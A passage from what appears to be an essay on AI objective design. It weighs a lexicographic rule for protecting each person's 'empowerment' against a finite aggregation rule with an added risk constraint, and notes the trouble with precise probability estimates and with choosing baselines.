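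A defender could reply that every real policy carries such risks, so the system should rank policies by first minimising the chance that anyone has zero empowerment, and use the finite scores only to break ties. But the system would then give up any amount of empowerment for everyone to reduce that chance from one in a billion to slightly less. It would also need very precise estimates of that chance, and these depend on whether the model records a nearly powerless person as having zero bits or a trillionth of a bit.

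The case for a guarantee is strongest when an AI system would knowingly take away someone's influence to benefit others. It is much weaker for small risks of an accident, which people accept whenever they travel or have an operation. An expected sum of logs treats both cases alike because it uses only the outcomes and their probabilities. A designer could treat them differently by using a finite rule for ordinary comparisons and adding a constraint, for example that the system must not raise anyone's chance of falling below 1 bit by more than one in a million. Both numbers would be debatable, and the constraint would need a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as in Nash's rule.
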